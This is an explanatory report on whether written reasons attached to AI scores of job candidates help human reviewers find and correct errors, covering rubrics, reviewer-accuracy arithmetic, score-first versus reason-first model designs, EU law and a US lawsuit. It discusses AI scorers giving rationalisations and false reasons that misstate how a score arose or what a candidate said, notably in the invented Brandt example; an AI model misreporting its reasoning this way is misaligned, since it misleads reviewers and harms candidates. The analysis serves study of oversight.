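# Explanations for AI scores of job candidates: can reviewers use them to find and correct errors?

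## How candidates are scored against separate criteria, and what reviewers are asked to do

Automated candidate assessment is the use of software to score job applications. The software takes a résumé, a written answer or a recorded interview and assigns a number to each criterion. A criterion is something the employer wants to know about, such as an ability (resolving conflict), a skill (programming in Python) or a required licence. Some systems also give a short reason for each score, known as per-criterion reasoning. A reviewer (a recruiter, hiring manager or trained assessor) sees the scores and can change them before the employer decides who goes forward.

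Written reasons are appealing because they give a reviewer something to check against what the candidate said, which a bare 2 out of 5 does not. Experiments can test whether reviewers do this check, and whether they then fix wrong scores or merely accept them with more confidence. But the results are hard to interpret without knowing what the scores measure, what a reviewer can do to them, and what makes a score wrong.

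### Competencies and rubrics

Employers scored abilities separately before there was software to do it. The practice began as a way to improve the ordinary job interview, in which the interviewer asks whatever seems useful and comes away with a general impression. According to *Structured Interviews* (2008), a guide from the US Office of Personnel Management, interviewers who work this way agree poorly with one another and predict job performance badly. In a structured interview, every candidate gets the same questions in the same order. Interviewers rate all the answers on a common scale, and they agree beforehand on what a good answer looks like.

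They rate competencies, which are job-related abilities such as problem solving or interpersonal skill. The employer first analyses the job to identify the abilities a new employee needs on arrival, and OPM suggests testing four to six of them in an interview. Experienced staff then write the questions and describe how employees at each level of ability would answer. These descriptions make up the rubric, the written standard for each score.

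OPM's scale has five levels, from 1 (awareness) to 5 (expert), defined by how hard a situation the person can handle and how much guidance they need. These definitions would be difficult to apply on their own, because level 3 covers "difficult" situations and level 4 "considerably difficult" ones. Interviewers therefore rely mainly on examples to tell the levels apart. For a question about dealing with difficult, hostile or distressed people, written for jobs in human resources, referring an employee to the right member of staff is an example of level 1. Restoring a working relationship between angry co-workers is level 3, and calming an emotionally charged meeting with outside stakeholders is level 5. Interviewers use the examples only as a guide, since candidates describe experiences that the panel didn't foresee.

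Rating each competency on its own evidence also guards against the halo effect, in which one overall impression pulls the separate scores together. In OPM's example, a candidate who speaks well gets a high mark for problem solving, regardless of the problem-solving ability they showed. A rubric does not eliminate this effect in people. In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) had professional recruiters and a commercial AI tool score the same set of about a thousand recorded interviews. The recruiters' scores for the first answer correlated above 0.80 with their scores for each later answer, although the questions targeted different competencies. The AI tool's correlations were between 0.49 and 0.56. Avery and colleagues call the recruiters' pattern anchoring, meaning that the first score influences the rest, and it looks much like a halo effect. The results are weaker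 evidence that the tool judged each answer independently, because noise in its scores would also lower the correlations.

The sentence explaining an AI score also replaces a note that interviewers write. OPM tells interviewers to record, as soon as the candidate has left, what the candidate answered, how the answer relates to the competency and why it deserves the rating. The person who writes that note at least also gave the rating, though people too can settle on a rating first and look for reasons afterwards.

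### From application to decision

The field experiment by Avery and colleagues is a good example of how an application proceeds, because it used a real platform and real applicants for three technology jobs in the United States. Applicants sent in a résumé and a short form. Those the researchers assigned to recorded interviews then received a link to five questions, including one about a time when they felt overwhelmed or stressed. They had a minute to practise each question and up to two minutes to answer it.

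The platform transcribed the recording and scored only the transcript, ignoring face and voice. Each answer received a score from 0 to 5 for communication and another for a competency matched to the question, such as composure. The final result was the average of these scores. The scoring model was trained on more than 125,000 interviews that experts had rated.

In that experiment the recruiters and the AI tool worked separately, so no reviewer saw an AI score. *Algorithmic Hiring in Practice* (Li, Lassiter and colleagues, 2021) gives useful evidence of what happens when reviewers do see scores. It draws on interviews with 15 recruiters and human-resources staff in the summer of 2020, a small group whose tools were older than today's. One manager with 41 completed tests used the predicted scores to decide which candidates' tests to read first. He checked the AI's marking by hand and regarded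 a large gap between its score and his own as a problem. He also set a cut-off based on the number of candidates and the spread of their scores. An analyst at another company said that candidates in the bottom tiers rarely got a review. A consultant with a background in industrial psychology objected to hard cut-offs, arguing that a score should supplement what the employer knows about a candidate.

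People can therefore intervene at several points. Before any scoring, the employer chooses the competencies, the rubric and the weights. OPM's *Structured Interviews*, the agency's online questions and answers, makes equal weights the default unless the employer documents a reason for others. Once the scores exist, a reviewer with the power to edit them can raise or lower the score on one criterion, which changes the average. A reviewer can also leave every score alone and advance or reject the candidate anyway. One recruiter whom Li and colleagues interviewed was afraid of losing a candidate, so he skipped the assessment, asked the questions himself, and considered the man the best hire he had made. A log of edited scores would not record that decision, so counting edits understates how often people overrule the software.

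### One answer and three scores

An invented candidate makes the reviewer's task concrete. Paula Brandt applies for a job as shift coordinator at a parcel depot. The employer asks her to describe a serious disagreement with a colleague, and the transcript of her answer runs as follows:

> Last autumn another coordinator and I clashed over who should ring customers when a delivery slot moved. Two customers never got a call, and he said in front of the whole team that it was my fault. I was annoyed, but I waited until the shift was over and asked him for ten minutes on our own. It turned out he was covering for someone off sick and thought the calls were mine. We agreed that I would do the morning calls and he would do the afternoon ones, starting that Monday. I emailed the arrangement to both our supervisors, and two weeks later we checked the call log together and found no missed calls.

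An AI system scores the answer from 1 to 5 on three competencies and gives a reason for each score. The last column shows the employer's rubric for the level the system chose.

| Competency | AI score | Reason beside the score | Rubric at that level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict resolution | 4 | Spoke to the colleague privately, heard his side and agreed a split of the calls that held. | Hears the other person's account and reaches an agreement that both keep. |
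| Communication | 3 | Explains the dispute clearly but did not tell the supervisors about the agreement. | Gives a clear account but leaves people who need to know uninformed. |
| Planning | 2 | Split the calls by time of day, set a start date and checked the log after two weeks. | Deals with the immediate problem and sets no further steps. |

To earn a 4 for communication, a candidate must give a clear account and tell everyone who needs to know. To earn a 4 for planning, a candidate must divide up the work, set a date and check the result. On this rubric, Brandt has earned a 4 on all three criteria.

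The reason given for the communication score is false, because Brandt says in the transcript that she emailed both supervisors. The reason therefore fails on evidence accuracy, which is whether a reason's claims about the candidate match the transcript or résumé. If the claim had been true, 3 would have been the correct score under the rubric.

Every detail in the reason for the planning score is true, but a division of work, a start date and a later check earn a 4 under the rubric, and the system gave a 2. The reason fails on consistency, which is whether the score follows from the stated reasons and the rubric. A reviewer can catch this error by comparing the reason with the rubric, but catching the false statement about the supervisors requires checking what Brandt said in the transcript.

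The conflict-resolution score passes both checks, but a reviewer cannot tell from reading the page whether hearing the colleague out and reaching a lasting agreement actually produced the 4. The system may have responded to the length of the answer, or to its fluent wording, and then generated a sentence that fits a 4. That sentence would be a rationalisation, a plausible reason for a score that something else produced, and the page would look the same to the reviewer. An explanation is faithful if the stated reasons are the ones that produced the score. Testing faithfulness requires intervening in the system, for instance by deleting the private conversation from the answer and running the scoring again to see whether the 4 drops, which a reviewer with a page of scores has no means of doing.

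An explanation can also have one of these properties without another. The false statement about the supervisors could be faithful, because if the system overlooked the email and marked Brandt down as a result, the statement gives the real cause of the 3. The planning reason is more suspect because nothing in it leads to a 2. A reviewer may fairly suspect that something unstated led to that score, but the system may instead have weighed exactly the steps it cited and misapplied the rubric.

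Even the checks that a reviewer can make take time. On the platform that Avery and colleagues used, each candidate gave five answers of up to two minutes, so a hundred candidates could produce nearly 17 hours of speech. Reading transcripts is faster than listening to recordings, but a reviewer who checks every statement against the source still does much of the work of scoring the interview from scratch.

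### Right scores, wrong scores and four outcomes

Brandt's planning score can be wrong only if there is a right one. In practice, the right score is the one trained people give when they apply the rubric carefully, and they don't always agree. Koenig, Tonidandel and colleagues (2023), in *Improving measurement and prediction in personnel selection*, trained scoring models to predict the combined rating of two experts, who had each rated the answers from 1 to 5. When their ratings differed by more than one point, the experts met and reviewed the definitions until they were within a point of each other, so a 3 and a 4 counted as agreement. When four recruiters in the experiment by Avery and colleagues scored the same 100 candidates, their ratings correlated at 0.66, which is respectable but well short of full agreement.

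A one-point gap is therefore often within the range where competent raters disagree. Brandt's planning score is well outside that range, since it is two points too low and contradicts the reason given for it. Her communication score is only one point off, but the false statement it is based on shows that it is an error. Scores also depend on the rubric. OPM's scale for human-resources jobs might place her handling of the dispute at 3, while this employer's scale places it at 4.

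Given a standard for the right score, a review of any one score can end in four ways. The reviewer can keep a right score, change a right score to a wrong one (a harmful override), keep a wrong score (overreliance on the AI), or change a wrong score to the right one (a correction). Someone who moves Brandt's planning score from 2 to 3 has improved it without correcting it, because 3 is still wrong under a strict count. Appropriate reliance means keeping right scores and rejecting wrong ones, so harmful overrides and overreliance both fall short of it.

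In a hypothetical example, 100 candidates each have one score, and 25 of the scores are wrong. Three reviewers go through the scores, and whenever a reviewer changes a wrong score, the new score is right.

| Reviewer | Right, kept | Right, changed | Wrong, kept | Wrong, corrected | Right after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 75 | 0 | 25 | 0 | 75 |
| Changes 10 scores | 73 | 2 | 17 | 8 | 81 |
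| Changes 30 scores | 57 | 18 | 13 | 12 | 69 |

The third reviewer is the most active and corrects the most errors, 12 compared with 8. But this reviewer also makes 18 harmful overrides, changing correct scores to wrong ones, which leaves the employer worse off than with no review. The number of correct scores after review is the original 75, plus the corrections, minus the harmful overrides, so a review helps only when corrections outnumber harmful overrides.

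Reviewers improve on the AI's accuracy only if they correct more scores than they spoil, which is hard when most scores are right to begin with. If the AI gets 75 of 100 scores right, a reviewer has to correct wrong scores at more than three times the rate at which he or she spoils right ones. Someone who corrects 60 per cent of the wrong scores (15) and spoils 20 per cent of the right ones (also 15) makes 30 changes and still ends with 75 right scores. If the AI got 90 right, the rate of correction would have to be more than nine times the rate of spoiling.

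A single measure can give the wrong impression of whether reasons help reviewers. Suppose the third reviewer sees a reason beside each score, trusts the AI more, and makes 5 corrections and 5 harmful overrides instead of 12 and 18. Accuracy rises from 69 to 75, but the number of errors caught falls by more than half. Reporting only the errors caught would make the reasons look harmful, while reporting only accuracy would hide the increase in uncorrected wrong scores from 13 to 20. Studies need to report both measures, along with the accuracy of the AI's scores without review.

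All of this assumes that the reviewer sees every score, which is doubtful given the habits that Li and colleagues recorded. If 15 of the 25 wrong scores belong to candidates below a cut-off and nobody opens those candidates' pages, even a reviewer who makes no mistakes can reach only 85 correct scores. Brandt's planning score could easily be one of the 15. Her three scores average 3.0, so the employer would reject her if the cut-off were 3.5. Her page already includes the sentence that shows the planning score is wrong, and correcting that score alone would raise her average to about 3.7.

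## How systems produce a score and the reasoning beside it

Several kinds of software could have produced Paula Brandt's score of 2 for planning and the sentence beside it about the divided calls, the start date and the later check. Some systems calculate the score with one program and write the explanation with another. In others, a single language model generates both, in whichever order the designer chose. A reviewer needs to know which design is in use to infer from the sentence where the 2 came from.

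### Models trained on human ratings

Before language models could write usable explanations, developers collected answers that trained people had rated and fitted a model to predict those ratings from the text. Koenig and colleagues used this method on 7,017 responses from applicants to more than 50 organisations, all for one competency, providing exceptional service. Such a model learns to reproduce the raters' scores, but its training doesn't require it to follow their reasoning.

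HireVue's *2025 Explainability Statement* (2025) describes a commercial system of this kind. The American company sells recorded interviews and tests to employers. An outside service transcribes the recording, and the later steps use only the transcript, so facial expression and tone of voice do not affect the score. A language model called CUSTARD, which HireVue adapted from the publicly released model RoBERTa, then converts the answer into a list of 768 numbers that represent its meaning in context. Each of the 19 competencies has its own version of CUSTARD. Finally, a regression model converts the list into a score. At its simplest, this model multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results.

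The weights come from human ratings. About 60 trained raters scored answers on a five-level rubric, from novice to expert, with two or three people rating each answer separately. Where they disagreed widely, HireVue rescored the answer or dropped it. Across 99,411 ratings, the models' scores correlated with the raters' at 0.69 on average, so they account for roughly half of the variation in the ratings. The company also designed the regression to reduce score differences between demographic groups. Brandt's score would therefore be a compromise between matching the raters and narrowing those differences, and a sentence about her answer would leave that out.

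HireVue gives recruiters a report that names the competencies, describes how the candidate did on each and gives an overall result relative to everyone else who took the assessment for that job. It recommends showing tiers such as top, middle and bottom, with numeric scores switched off. HireVue calls the explanations individualised, but it also writes that explaining a score essentially means describing the competency and the level the candidate reached. Such an explanation starts from the score, so two candidates with a 2 for planning would get the same description of a weak planner, even if one had no plan and the model had wrongly marked down the other's good one. A reviewer could compare the description with the transcript, but the description wouldn't show which part of the answer had led to the 2.

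### Highlights, bars and "what if" statements

To tie an explanation to one candidate's answer, developers have to work out what each part of the answer contributed. With a simple model they can read this off directly. HireVue's *Explainability Statement*, an earlier edition with a 2022 copyright, describes a system that combined a language model with a plain list of the words in the answer, ignoring their order. The word "team", for instance, raised the teamwork score. In a model that uses only such a list, the score is a sum:

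score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Here b is a starting value, each x is 1 if a particular word appears and 0 otherwise, and each w is the weight of that word. When a word appears, its weight is exactly the amount that word adds to the score, so software that highlights "team" and prints its weight accurately describes the calculation.

In CUSTARD a word has no fixed weight, because its effect depends on the words around it. HireVue therefore deletes a sentence or phrase, scores the answer again and records the change. The company pooled these results and found that phrases such as "handle change very easily" had large effects in its adaptability model. It concluded that its models match the raters' rubric well, but it gives no figures for that match. The pooled results also describe the models in general, so a recruiter could not learn from them which sentence lowered Brandt's score.

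The same method can produce highlights for a single candidate. Suppose a trained model gives Brandt 3.6 for conflict resolution, but 3.1 when the software removes the sentence in which she waits for the shift to end and asks her colleague for ten minutes alone. The highlight on that sentence would represent the half-point drop. But this method can miss phrases that affect the score. If the email to the supervisors and the joint check of the call log are each enough to earn credit for following up, removing only one doesn't change the score, so neither phrase is highlighted, even though removing both might lower the score by a full point. Some methods average the effect over many combinations of deletions, which divides the credit between the two phrases but requires running the model many more times.

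Bars usually show either the criterion scores or the amount each contributes to the overall score. With equal weights, Brandt's scores of 4, 3 and 2 contribute 1.33, 1.00 and 0.67 to her average of 3.0. Bars of those lengths show exactly how the average was calculated, but not why she received a 2 for planning.

A "what if" statement describes a change that would have led to a different result. "With a 4 for planning, this candidate would have passed the cut-off of 3.5" is true by arithmetic. To support "If she had named the person responsible for the check, her planning score would have been 3", someone has to edit the answer, run the scoring again and get a 3. A language model can generate the same sentence without running anything, and a reviewer reading it could not tell whether the test was done.

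Even an explanation produced by rerunning the model shows only what changed the score. If it highlighted "I was annoyed" as lowering the conflict resolution score by half a point, the reviewer would still need the rubric to see that the deduction was wrong.

### Score first or reason first

A large language model generates its output piece by piece. Each piece depends on the instructions, the candidate's answer and everything generated so far, so it matters whether the score or the reasoning comes first.

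Maity, Deroy and Sarkar (2025), in *Towards Smarter Hiring*, gave language models 3,890 transcripts of practice job interviews to assess on six criteria, including fluency and relevance. For each criterion, the prompt requested a score from 0 to 5, then every error, then suggestions. The model generated the fluency score before it listed disfluencies, so the list could not have influenced the score. The list might still identify the right cause, if the hesitations it names did lower the score. But a model that has just generated a 2 tends to continue with text that suits a 2, whatever produced the number. GPT-4 Turbo, the best model in the study and now several generations old, gave average scores close to those of three HR managers, but the managers were better at pointing out errors.

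When the reason comes first, its wording can affect the score. Let *a* be the candidate's answer, *r* the reason and *s* the score, and let P(s | a) be the probability of each score given the answer. A score-first system draws *s* from P(s | a) and then *r* from P(r | a, s). A reason-first system draws *r* from P(r | a) and then *s* from P(s | a, r). The reason-first score depends on the answer as well as the reason, so generating the reason first does little to guarantee that the score is based on it.

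The model may take the score straight from the answer. It could write a true sentence about Brandt's divided calls, start date and later check, then give the same 2 it would have given without that sentence. The answer may also influence both the reason and the score. If fluent wording makes a high score more likely, it may also make the model more likely to pick favourable details for the reason. The reason would then agree with the score but leave out the fluency that influenced both, making it a rationalisation even though it came before the score. To tell these cases apart, researchers can change the reason, keep the answer the same and see whether the score changes.

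In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) audit language models that screen résumés. They check whether the models' stated reasons agree with the résumé and the screening rules, but acknowledge that agreement does not show whether an explanation represents the model's internal computation.

Many current models also generate hidden reasoning before the visible reply, which makes the order of the score and explanation in that reply even less informative. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared automated graders, including language models that ran at their vendors' default reasoning settings and returned a verdict with an explanation. When a model generates hidden reasoning, it may have reached its score there, even if the reply gives the score before the explanation. The explanation is a separate text and may omit whatever mattered in the hidden reasoning.

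The order of the score and the reasoning also affects the quality of the scores, although the evidence comes from outside hiring. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had two fairly small language models check answers to medical and scientific questions against a list of criteria. They compared writing a critique before the verdict, writing one after it and writing none. Giving the verdict first was the most accurate in five of eight settings. In seven of the eight, critiques written after the verdict also supported it more often than critiques written before it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weaker model may write an inaccurate critique and then base a wrong verdict on it.

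The critiques that matched their verdicts best were written after the verdict, when they could no longer influence it, so a good match between reason and score is weak evidence that the reason produced the score. These measurements are limited because larger language models supplied both the correct answers and the ratings of consistency, with no human check. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that models that normally explained themselves before the verdict made judgments less consistent with one another when told to give the verdict alone, which is a reason for caution about dropping the explanation. An employer can't assume that either order will give better scores, and would have to compare them on its own rubric.

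### One call for all criteria or one for each

Maity and colleagues used one prompt to score all six criteria in a single call. When the model scored relevance, the fourth criterion, its output already contained the scores, errors and advice for the first three, any of which could affect the relevance score. Using a separate call for each criterion prevents earlier output from affecting later scores. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* used separate calls for its main results for this reason, following earlier recommendations meant to prevent halo effects.

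Zhang and colleagues found that putting all criteria into one call lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings. The smaller of their two models scored more leniently, especially on criteria early or in the middle of the list rather than near the end. The larger model changed much less. Separate calls cost more and can still produce a halo effect, because each one receives the whole answer. If fluent wording raises scores, it can raise Brandt's score in all three calls.

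*Automated Multiple Mini Interview (MMI) Scoring* (Huynh, Guerin and Callwood, 2026) describes a system with a separate agent for each criterion. Each agent is a language model with its own prompt and a single task. The study is about university admissions, but the task is close to the one on Brandt's page. Applicants for healthcare courses described how they would console a grieving friend or settle a conflict in a team, and expert assessors rated their interpersonal skills from 1 to 7.

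One agent first removes filler words, repetition and introductions from the transcript. Nine scoring agents then each score the answer on one criterion. Each scoring agent receives the question, its criterion, the scale, the cleaned answer and three answers that people have scored, chosen from near the bottom, middle and top of the ratings for that criterion. It returns a single number with no explanation, as its prompt requires.

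Huynh and colleagues had 1,001 responses to four questions, and measured agreement with the assessors by quadratic weighted kappa. This statistic is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and it counts a miss of two points four times as heavily as a miss of one. Results depended a great deal on the model:

| Model | Average kappa | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.621 | 0.871 |
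| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.618 | 1.28 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 0.466 | 1.01 |
| GPT-5 | 0.432 | 1.25 |

Llama 4 Maverick's scores typically differed from the human ratings by a little under one point. This is a modest result because 85 per cent of the human ratings were 4, 5 or 6. Based on the averages and spread that the study reports, giving every applicant a 5 would produce a mean squared error of about 1.1, lower than that of Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5. Its kappa would be zero, though, because a constant score cannot separate strong applicants from weak ones. Agreement also varied by question. For Llama 4 Maverick, it ranged from 0.434 for a public dispute involving several people to 0.711 for the team conflict.

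Huynh and colleagues describe this as reliability comparable to human experts, but they give no figure for how well the assessors agreed with one another on these interviews. Their human comparison comes from two school essay tasks, where pairs of human raters agreed at 0.620 and 0.530 and the system reached 0.638 and 0.663.

It is also unclear how much the separate agents contributed, because they were given cleaned transcripts and examples chosen for each criterion. On the question about the grieving friend, agreement rose from 0.363 with the best single prompt to 0.533 with the agents. The researchers also tried training a smaller Llama model instead of prompting a large one. On raw transcripts, separate models for each criterion did worse than a single model (0.170 against 0.247), but on cleaned transcripts they did better (0.316 against 0.257). Splitting up the criteria seems to have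 helped only in combination with other changes.

Huynh and colleagues list the lack of explainability among their study's limitations. They call a "black box" scorer a barrier to trust and adoption, and say that future versions should give justifications that cite the rubric and quote the applicant. But if the agents have to write a reason before the score, the scores may change, and the 0.621 would then no longer describe the system. If they write the reason afterwards, the score can stay the same, but the reason played no part in producing it. The human assessors had watched the video, while the agents had only a transcript, so the agents' justifications could never mention a gesture or a pause that influenced the ratings they were trying to match.

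One of their experiments shows that a reason can be only loosely tied to a score, even when the scoring model receives the reason as input. Llama 4 Maverick wrote a justification of up to 150 words for each criterion, with direct quotations and a suggested score. The researchers then trained two smaller models to predict the human ratings from the applicant's answer, the justification and the suggested score. The smaller models' final scores matched the suggested ones only 37 to 52 per cent of the time, and some of those matches must be chance, given how many ratings fell between 4 and 6. Departing from a poor suggestion could bring the final score closer to the human rating, but a justification printed beside that score would often have supported a different one.

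### Labels and quotations

A system can also break its reasoning into claims small enough to check. One of the six formats that Roy and colleagues tested has the model label the evidence for each qualification as present, absent or unclear. They built 210 résumés for 14 jobs in India, adding or removing evidence for particular qualifications, so they knew what each résumé contained. One résumé for a backend software engineer includes the phrase "wrote SQL queries". Removing that phrase should change the label for SQL from present to absent.

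Labels can be tied to the result more firmly than sentences can. If the employer's rule is to shortlist everyone with all the required qualifications, the labels decide the outcome, and a reviewer who corrects one can see whether the outcome changes. If the model also gives a separate score out of 100, the labels may or may not have affected that score. The labels can be wrong in either case. When Roy and colleagues removed required evidence, the rate at which models detected that it was missing ranged from 26 to 87 per cent.

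The "unclear" label gives the model an alternative to guessing and shows the reviewer where to look. Labels also separate whether a candidate meets a requirement from whether the employer has waived it, which a sentence can easily blur. Roy and colleagues point out that waiving a requirement can change the decision without showing that the candidate meets it. If an employer waives the SQL requirement, the record should still mark SQL "absent", with the waiver noted beside it.

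If the system quotes a passage to support a score, the reviewer can look for it in the transcript. A language model generates quotations as it does any other text and can get them wrong, but ordinary software can search the transcript for the exact words and reject a quotation that isn't there. This search shows only that the candidate said the words. They may not support the score, and they may have had no effect on it.

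Quotation also works poorly for errors like the one in Brandt's communication score. The system's reason was that she did not tell the supervisors, and no passage can prove that she left something out. A system can at most quote the closest passage it found. In her case that would be "I emailed the arrangement to both our supervisors", which would expose the mistake at once. But if a cleaning step like the one Huynh and colleagues used had dropped the email as an unimportant detail, the scoring agent's reason would match the cleaned answer. The reviewer would have to go back to the original transcript to find the error.

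### Totals from a formula and totals from the model

Employers usually also want one number or recommendation for each candidate. The software can calculate a total from the criterion scores with a fixed formula, or the language model can generate the total directly.

A fixed formula multiplies each criterion score by a weight and adds the results. If the weights sum to 1, correcting a score changes the total by the size of the correction times the weight. Zhang and colleagues use a similar formula for criteria that a response either meets or doesn't. They add the weights of the criteria met, which can be negative for faults, and divide by the sum of the positive weights. Suppose an employer gives experience with web interfaces and SQL a weight of 2 each, and automated testing a weight of 1. If an engineer has all three but the system wrongly labels the SQL experience absent, the engineer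 gets 3 out of 5, or 60 per cent. When a reviewer corrects the label, the total rises to 100 per cent.

In *AutoScreen-FW* (2026), a framework for screening résumés, the model itself outputs the final judgment, along with separate scores for content, structure and language. A model prompted to base its judgment on the criterion scores may not do so, for the same reasons that a score may not follow from the sentence before it.

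The difference matters when a reviewer makes a correction. Suppose the model that scored Brandt also generated an overall score of 3. The table shows what happens as a reviewer corrects her planning score from 2 to 4 and then her communication score from 3 to 4.

| Type of total | As scored (4, 3, 2) | Planning corrected (4, 3, 4) | Both corrected (4, 4, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula, equal weights | 3.00 | 3.67 | 4.00 |
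| Formula, half the weight on conflict resolution | 3.25 | 3.75 | 4.00 |
| Stated by the model | 3 | 3 until someone changes it | 3 until someone changes it |

Correcting the planning score is enough for Brandt to pass the 3.5 cut-off with either formula. Correcting only the communication score would bring Brandt to 3.33 with equal weights. The reviewer can calculate this in advance to see which correction matters most.

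The stated total stays at 3, even though the scores on the page are now two 4s and a 3. If the employer applies the cut-off to the stated total, Brandt is still rejected even though the reviewer has fixed the error. The reviewer could change the total by hand, but there is no rule for what it should be. Running the whole assessment again could bring back the wrong planning score. Giving the model the corrected scores and asking for a new total might produce a 4, or another 3 with a new reason.

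Roy and colleagues found other problems with overall scores that a model states itself. For each model, they looked for the score out of 100 that best separated the résumés it would shortlist from those it would reject. This cutoff was 53 for one model and 73 for two others, so a résumé scored 60 could be shortlisted by one model and rejected by another. For one model, MiniMax-M3, the backend engineer's average score fell from 72.0 to 59.5 when the researchers removed three required qualifications, yet it recommended shortlisting every version. The models also gave required qualifications unequal importance in 39 of 56 combinations of job and model. An employer may well want unequal weights, but these came from the model, and the employer could discover them only by running an experiment.

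A formula that averages scores can hide a disqualifying gap. A nurse with excellent interpersonal scores but no licence could still get a high total, whereas a model that states its own total might take the missing licence into account. Employers who use a formula can add a rule that rejects anyone without the licence, and a reviewer can read that rule and check whether the software applied it correctly.

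Even with a formula, the effect of a correction is hard to predict if the final result is a ranking. HireVue reports the overall result relative to other candidates for the job, so an extra 0.67 might move Brandt past dozens of people or none. The tier she starts in also affects whether anyone makes the correction. In the sample workflow from HireVue's earlier statement, the recruiter advances candidates in the top tier, watches the interviews of those in the middle, and watches those in the lowest tier only if there are too few other candidates.

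## Four views of what the reasoning is for

A reviewer who corrects Paula Brandt's planning score has used the sentence beside it to find an error. People disagree about whether such sentences usually help reviewers find errors, or are even meant to. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) lists five purposes an explanation can serve: winning acceptance for a system, justifying a single decision, revealing faulty reasoning so that someone can correct it, helping developers improve the model, and helping everyone involved to learn over the longer term. These purposes can conflict. For example, a sentence that makes recruiters comfortable with a system may not help them find its mistakes.

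Supporters of written reasons expect candidates and reviewers to use them to challenge wrong scores. Critics reply that the reasons mostly persuade people to accept whatever score they see, or that the reasons misreport how the system reached the score. Others would rather test the system on many candidates, or use scores simple enough for anyone to recalculate.

### Reasons give people something to dispute

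Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist who directs the Center for Responsible AI at New York University, wants hiring software to carry labels like those on food. As NYU's *Hiring and AI* describes the proposal, candidates would first see a list of the criteria. Rejected candidates would get a second list showing where they fell short of the criteria or compared badly with other applicants.

A candidate who knows only that she was rejected cannot tell whether the employer misread her answer, wanted something she lacks or preferred other people. If Brandt learned that she lost a point for not telling the supervisors, she could cite the sentence where she says she emailed them. Stoyanovich also wants managers to see which factors the software uses, so they can decide whether to change them. If a manager found that the software marked people down for employment gaps and removed that factor,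 every applicant with a gap would benefit, including those who never complained.

In *A cold, technical decision-maker*, Woodruff, Anderson and colleagues (2020) distinguish two aims a candidate might have. Contestability is the ability to challenge a decision, and recourse is the ability to correct faulty or incomplete data and find out what would bring a different result next time. They also report that researchers increasingly recognize that explanations alone support neither aim well. An appeal needs to arrive before the employer fills the job and reach someone who will read it and has the authority to change the score.

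Woodruff and colleagues held five workshops in late 2019 with 60 people in Finland, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. One scenario they prepared for discussion was screening job applicants. Participants saw AI as applying rigid criteria and unable to make subjective or morally complex judgments. They wanted what the researchers call negotiability, the ability to go beyond the formal criteria and work flexibly around the system. The group was small and the scenarios were hypothetical, but the finding suggests a gap in the case for written reasons. A reason based on a rubric helps a candidate who thinks the system misapplied the rubric, but is less help to one who thinks the rubric should not apply to her. For example, she may have learned to settle disputes while caring for a relative, when the rubric recognises only disputes at work.

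### What European law assumes

The European Union's AI Act classes software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. Under Article 14, the company that supplies such a system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The overseer must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. Article 26 requires the employer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

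These provisions assume that a trained person who understands a score and has the power to change it will notice when it is wrong. That may be true, but Article 14 sets no measure of effective oversight, such as the share of wrong scores that reviewers correct or the share of right scores they make wrong.

Article 86 gives candidates the right to ask an employer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of a high-risk system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when the employer bases the decision on the system's output, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the candidate considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. This is much less than a right to the reasoning on each criterion. An employer might tell Brandt that software scored three competencies, that her average was 3.0 and that the cut-off was 3.5. That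 answer arguably covers both the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but Brandt would not learn from it about the mistake over the email.

None of the high-risk duties apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July and postponed them (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 86 is in a different chapter, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems are in the postponed chapter, so candidates probably can't rely on it before December 2027 either.

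Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation already restricts decisions with significant effects that rest solely on automated processing. When such a decision is allowed because of a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the result. Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 22 may still apply to an employer whose human reviewer accepts nearly every score. In the *SCHUFA* judgment of 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives the score draws strongly on it.

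The same court explained what counts as meaningful information in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). The case concerned a customer who was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A formula alone would not be enough. The court suggested that a company might meet this duty by telling the customer how far different data would have changed the result.

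None of these provisions mentions faithfulness or sets a test for it. The judgment comes closest to requiring it, because a rationalisation does not describe the procedure "actually applied". A false account of the main elements of a decision would also be hard to defend as a meaningful explanation under Article 86. But none expressly requires the employer to test the explanation before sending it.

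### The suit against Eightfold

The United States has no general federal law of this kind, but two job applicants are trying to establish similar rights through a 1970 credit-reporting law. On 20 January 2026, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued Eightfold AI, a California company whose software scores applicants from 0 to 5 for employers that include Microsoft and PayPal. They allege in *Kistler et al v. Eightfold AI Inc* (2026) that Eightfold bases the scores partly on information that applicants never supplied, such as social media profiles and location data. They also allege that employers typically look only at highly ranked candidates, and that applicants have no meaningful chance to see or dispute their scores first.

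The applicants are complaining about secrecy and do not claim that the scores are biased. Mondaq's *AI Hiring Under Fire* points out the complaint about secrecy and quotes Kistler as saying, "they're not giving me any feedback, so I can't address the issues."

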